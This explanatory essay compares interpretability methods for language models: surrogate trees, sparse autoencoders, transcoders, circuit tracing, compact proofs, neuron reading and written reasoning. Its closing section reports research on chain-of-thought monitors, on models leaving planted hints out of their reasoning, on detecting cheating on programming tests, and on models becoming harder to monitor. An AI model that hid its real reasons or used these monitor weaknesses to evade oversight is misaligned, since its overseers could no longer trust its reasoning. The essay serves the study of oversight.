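| OpenAIMod | 68% | 0.28 | 57% | 0.67 |
| XSTest | 63% | 0.08 | 60% | 0.66 |

The two surrogates agree with the judge equally often on BeaverTails. But if "harmful" is the positive class, an F1 score of 0.16 means that the tree and the judge both labelled a prompt harmful in under 3% of cases and disagreed in 27%. The tree therefore explains almost none of the judge's refusals. The 99% on HarmBench is unimpressive too, because that data set consists of harmful requests and a single leaf labelled "harmful" would probably do about as well.

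Gajcin et al. report these scores without the number of leaves or rules, so they can't be placed on a fidelity–size curve. A small user test suggests that the explanations were too large, or at least hard to read. Eighteen colleagues each saw one of the two explanations and predicted the judge's answers to ten prompts. They were right 60% of the time with the concept rules and 58% with the word tree, compared with about 50% for guessing. Gajcin et al. conclude that participants struggled to understand even the more faithful explanation.

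*Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) shows the trade-off more directly. It describes surrogates that use observable features of essays to predict the scores given by DeBERTa, a fairly small language model. Small linear surrogates had a moderate R², while a random forest reached between 0.81 and 0.95 and did best in every condition. The forest is also opaque, so it mainly shows how much of the model's scoring these features can account for. The remaining 5% to 19% of the variation could come from missing features or from the forest's errors.

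An analyst who writes the prompts can avoid extracting features from text. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) prompted a language model with many simulated scenarios and fitted a regression to its predictions. The regression coefficients revealed biases and inaccuracies in what the model had learned about medicine. A tree would work on the same data, since each simulated patient has features such as age and kidney function. But such a surrogate describes the model's behaviour only on prompts written that way, and the model might make different predictions from a doctor's untidy notes.

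Local surrogates are another option. *LAMP* (2025) takes the factors a language model names when explaining an answer and fits a linear formula to show how the model's answer depends on them near that case. *Learning to Explain* (2025) measures the surrogate's agreement with the language model, and also tests the surrogate's reasons by removing the sentence it ranks as most important and checking whether the model's decision changes.

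Even when the surrogate is another language model, it may agree with the original for different reasons. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked when an open model can explain a closed one, whose internals outsiders can't inspect. Across 11 models, they found much higher agreement on predictions than on which words mattered, which they measured by deleting words one at a time. Part of the agreement on predictions seems to come from both models being right. Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, with independent errors, agree on 82% of them even if they work in completely different ways.

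### Replacing parts of the network

A replacement model replaces some of a network's parts with readable ones, so building one requires access to the network's internals. A typical language model has a stack of layers, each with two main components. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a block of neurons called an MLP then processes each position separately. Each neuron outputs one number, its activation, and the MLP's output combines thousands of these.

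A neuron often activates on several apparently unrelated inputs, which long made researchers doubt that neurons were the right units to read. A sparse autoencoder re-describes the activations with a longer list of learned features, only a few of which are active at once. (Unlike an income or a debt, these features have no names until someone works out what they respond to.) If $x$ is the list of activations at one token, the autoencoder computes

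$$f=\text{ReLU}(W_1x+b_1),\qquad \hat x=W_2f+b_2,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training chooses the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ to minimise

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i.$$

The first term measures how badly the features rebuild the activations, and the second pushes most features to zero. The sum has the same form as the one for trees, with feature strength in place of the number of leaves. After training, researchers usually count the active features per token. *Context-Adaptive Inference* lists the number of active concepts as a measure of simplicity, alongside tree depth and rule count.

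The curve of error against the number of active features resembles a fidelity–size curve. Suppose $x$ is a sum of five features at right angles, with strengths 6, 3, 2, 1 and 1. The squared strengths add up to 51, so keeping only the strongest feature leaves an error of 15/51, or 29%. Keeping two features leaves 12%, three leaves 4%, four leaves 2%, and all five leaves no error.

The active features are like a path through a tree, and the full list of features is like the whole tree. A reader who wants to understand one prediction needs only the active features, but an auditor of the whole network may have to examine millions. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4 (*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024). When they put its reconstructions back into the network, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with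 a tenth of the computing power.

A low reconstruction error, like a tree's fidelity, should be judged against a baseline. Researchers who fitted autoencoders to networks with random weights found that the usual summary scores often can't show whether the features reflect anything the network learned. They recommend comparing each result with one from an untrained network.

An autoencoder describes activations at one point in the network but not how the network computes them. Each of its features typically combines many neurons, so tracing a feature back through an MLP gives a huge circuit. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), addressed this with transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input using a few active features. A transcoder is a surrogate for one block of the network, fitted to that block's outputs much as a tree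 is fitted to a classifier's.

### Circuit tracing

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*, published in March 2025, replaces all the MLPs in an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder. According to Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, a cross-layer transcoder reads the input of the MLP at each layer and predicts the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones. The model's attention stays in place.

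The largest replacement gave the model's most likely next token on 50% of prompts, according to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the paper. That is far better than chance, since there are tens of thousands of tokens to choose from. But a replacement that picks a different token half the time soon diverges from the model when writing a whole answer.

A local replacement model explains a single prompt. It keeps the original network's attention patterns on that prompt and adds a correction wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's, so its output on that prompt is exactly the same as the network's. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence of fidelity. Fidelity depends on how much of the output comes from readable features and how much from the corrections.

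With the attention patterns fixed, the effect of one feature on another is linear, so the researchers can draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the corrections and the possible next tokens. Its edges show how much each node contributes to later ones.

The full graph is too large to read, and the researchers prune it by influence. They scale the absolute contributions into each node so that they add up to 1 and put them in a matrix $A$. The influence of one node on another, summed over all routes, is then

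$$A+A^2+A^3+\dots=(I-A)^{-1}-I.$$

If feature F supplies 70% of the input to the predicted token, and the word "Dallas" supplies 90% of the input to F, then "Dallas" has an influence of 0.63 on the token through F. The program ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the top ones that together account for 80% of the total, typically about a tenth of the nodes. This is similar to pruning a tree to a chosen fidelity, but the 80% measures contributions within the graph rather than how often the graph's answers match the network's.

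The researchers check a graph by changing the original network. In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Texas between "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento". Surrogate trees can't be tested this way, because their splits don't correspond to parts of the model. Lindsey and colleagues said their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

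A replacement can also match the output but misrepresent the steps. A network might first compute whether A and B are both true and then combine the result with C, while the transcoder replacing it has a single feature for "A, B and C". *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder rewrote a circuit of several steps as a sum of one-step circuits. Training rewards it for using few active features, and the one-step circuits use fewer.

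### Proofs and sparse networks

As with trees, sampling can't rule out a large disagreement. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested explanations by turning them into proofs that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy (*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024). An explanation's size is the amount of computing needed to check its proof, and its quality is how close the proved minimum is to the network's true accuracy.

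They used small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained to output the largest of several numbers. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are $64^4$ inputs, or about 17 million. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy but doesn't explain how it works. A shorter proof uses the fact that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it. This proof only requires checking the worst case for combinations of three numbers, of which there are $64^3$, or about 260,000. The minimum accuracy it establishes is lower than the true accuracy because it is calculated using the worst case for everything left unchecked.

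Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to 151 networks. Shorter proofs required more understanding of how the network works, and for proofs of the same length, a more faithful understanding gave a higher proved minimum. The main obstacle was small irregularities in the weights. Each one hardly affects the output, but a proof has to allow for the possibility that their harmful effects all add up, and this problem gets worse as networks grow. No one can currently apply the method to a large language model, but it is the closest equivalent in this field to the maximum deviation between a tree and a classifier.

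As in tree regularization, OpenAI researchers trained networks to be easier to explain. In 2025 they trained language models on Python code with most of the weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. For a given task, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they then removed every part the network didn't need. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary networks that predict text equally well.

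With the same total number of weights, a sparser network is easier to interpret but predicts text less well. Sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of the same ability, so developers are unlikely to use them in place of their main models. The researchers also trained sparse networks whose internal activations correspond to those of an existing dense network. These act as surrogates, so their explanations again depend on how faithfully they match the original.

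### Reading single neurons

If neurons are readable after all, no replacement is needed. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence against neurons being readable. A famous neuron in an early image model responded to both cats and cars, but he thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article. Counting positive and negative activations separately, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, but he presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

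In the companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues report figures for both size and fidelity. They tested a version of Qwen3.6 that sends each token to a few specialised blocks of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero raised the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, another language model distinguished passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

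The remaining 7.8% is still a lot to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counts the neurons that 23 open models need per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. This is the minimum-fidelity rule for choosing a tree's size, applied to neurons.

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
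| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

As Gemma 3 models grow, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rises twentyfold. At one second per neuron, reading 286,000 neurons would take more than three days for a single token. For Goodfire's own test model, inneratom-ai puts the share at 12%, counting all the active neurons, including those in a shared block that Tigges and colleagues left untouched.

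These counts overstate the work needed to explain one behaviour, because they cover everything the model needs to predict the token well. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, a circuit of about 100 neurons is enough.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. Their work, part of a fellowship at Anthropic, supports much of Cammarata's argument. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. One neuron in a Llama model helps produce "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. Its effect on the output is easy to describe, even though the subjects that activate it seem unrelated. Shone and Dunlap also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, though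 most of these represent related concepts.

Newsroom America's summary quotes two sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, puts the share of a leading model's internals that anyone understands at under 0.01%. Both sides could be right. Describing each neuron is like making the test at each node of a tree readable, but a tree with a million readable tests is still too large for anyone to understand.

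### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text is far easier to read than a graph of features. Reading it requires no fitting and no access to the network's internals. But developers don't train the model to make the text match its internal computation, so the text can leave out what determined the answer.

Researchers usually test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by asking a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C only when the hint is present, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention it. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran this test with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet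 and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

Both models are now old, and the figures may not hold for current ones. The hint test checks whether the text gives the model's actual reason for its answer. This is a much harder standard than most studies of surrogate trees apply, since fidelity usually means only matching the model's answers. A text that argues for C and ends with C matches the model's answer perfectly, whatever the model's reason was, just as a tree that splits on rent can match a model that uses income.

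*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, proposes a wider set of tests, of three kinds. According to a summary of the paper, the first kind changes the input and checks whether a monitor, usually another language model, can detect the effect in the reasoning. The second checks whether the reasoning reveals which method the model used on a problem with known solutions. The third checks whether a monitor can predict a property of the output, such as whether the model cheated on a programming test.

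A monitor's score is the share of real cases it catches multiplied by the share of harmless cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that always gives the same answer, such as raising an alarm every time, scores 0, as it would with kappa.

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan and colleagues found that reading a model's reasoning works better than watching its actions alone, and that current models were generally but not perfectly monitorable. Longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor, a trade-off similar to the one between fidelity and size in trees. But length does not guarantee this, since in Chen and colleagues' test the texts that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it.

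Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve. Their paper, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studies two indirect measures, which they call imperfect, of how informative that reasoning is. The first is how well a model solves problems without writing anything down, which improves as models get better at predicting text. The second is how much a model can control what it writes, which further training by trial and error can increase.

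The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion in December 2026. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. Without written steps, GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed problems of about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The more a model can work out without writing, the less a reader can assume that the written steps were necessary for the answer. OpenAI's own tests also found less evidence of misbehaviour in Astra's reasoning than in that of earlier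 models, according to company documentation quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

### Four kinds of explanation

| | What stands in for the model | Size | Test of fidelity | How size and fidelity trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate tree for a classifier of tabular data | a tree fitted to the model's outputs | leaves, or tests on a path | agreement on fresh inputs | more leaves usually raise agreement, at a rate that depends on the model |
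| Tree or rules over text features | a surrogate fitted to a language model's labels | leaves or rules, plus the effort of judging each feature | agreement and F1 on fresh texts | agreement stops rising when the features run out |
| Replacement model | readable parts that imitate the network's own | active features per token, or nodes in a graph | reconstruction error, matching next tokens, changes to the original network | more active features lower the error, but the graph soon becomes unreadable |
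| Written reasoning | the model's own text | length of the text | planted hints, and what a monitor can detect | longer texts are often more informative, with no guarantee |

The sizes in this table aren't comparable. A split at an income of 40,000 dollars has an exact meaning, while a feature in a replacement model needs a description that may be wrong. A graph with 12 features could therefore be much harder to read than a tree with 12 leaves, and we can't tell how much harder from the experiments on people reading trees.

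The fidelity scores don't measure the same thing either. A tree that matches 95% of loan decisions chooses between two options, while a replacement that matches 50% of next tokens chooses among tens of thousands, so the two percentages can't be compared directly. A 25% rate of mentioning hints measures honesty about a single cause and isn't comparable with either figure. An attribution graph or a piece of written reasoning also explains only one output, unlike a global tree.

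Written reasoning is the least like a surrogate tree, because it can help produce the answer it explains. The model generates each token from the ones before it, so editing the reasoning can change the answer, whereas editing a surrogate tree has no effect on the model's decisions. This difference holds only on tasks where the model needs to write its steps down.
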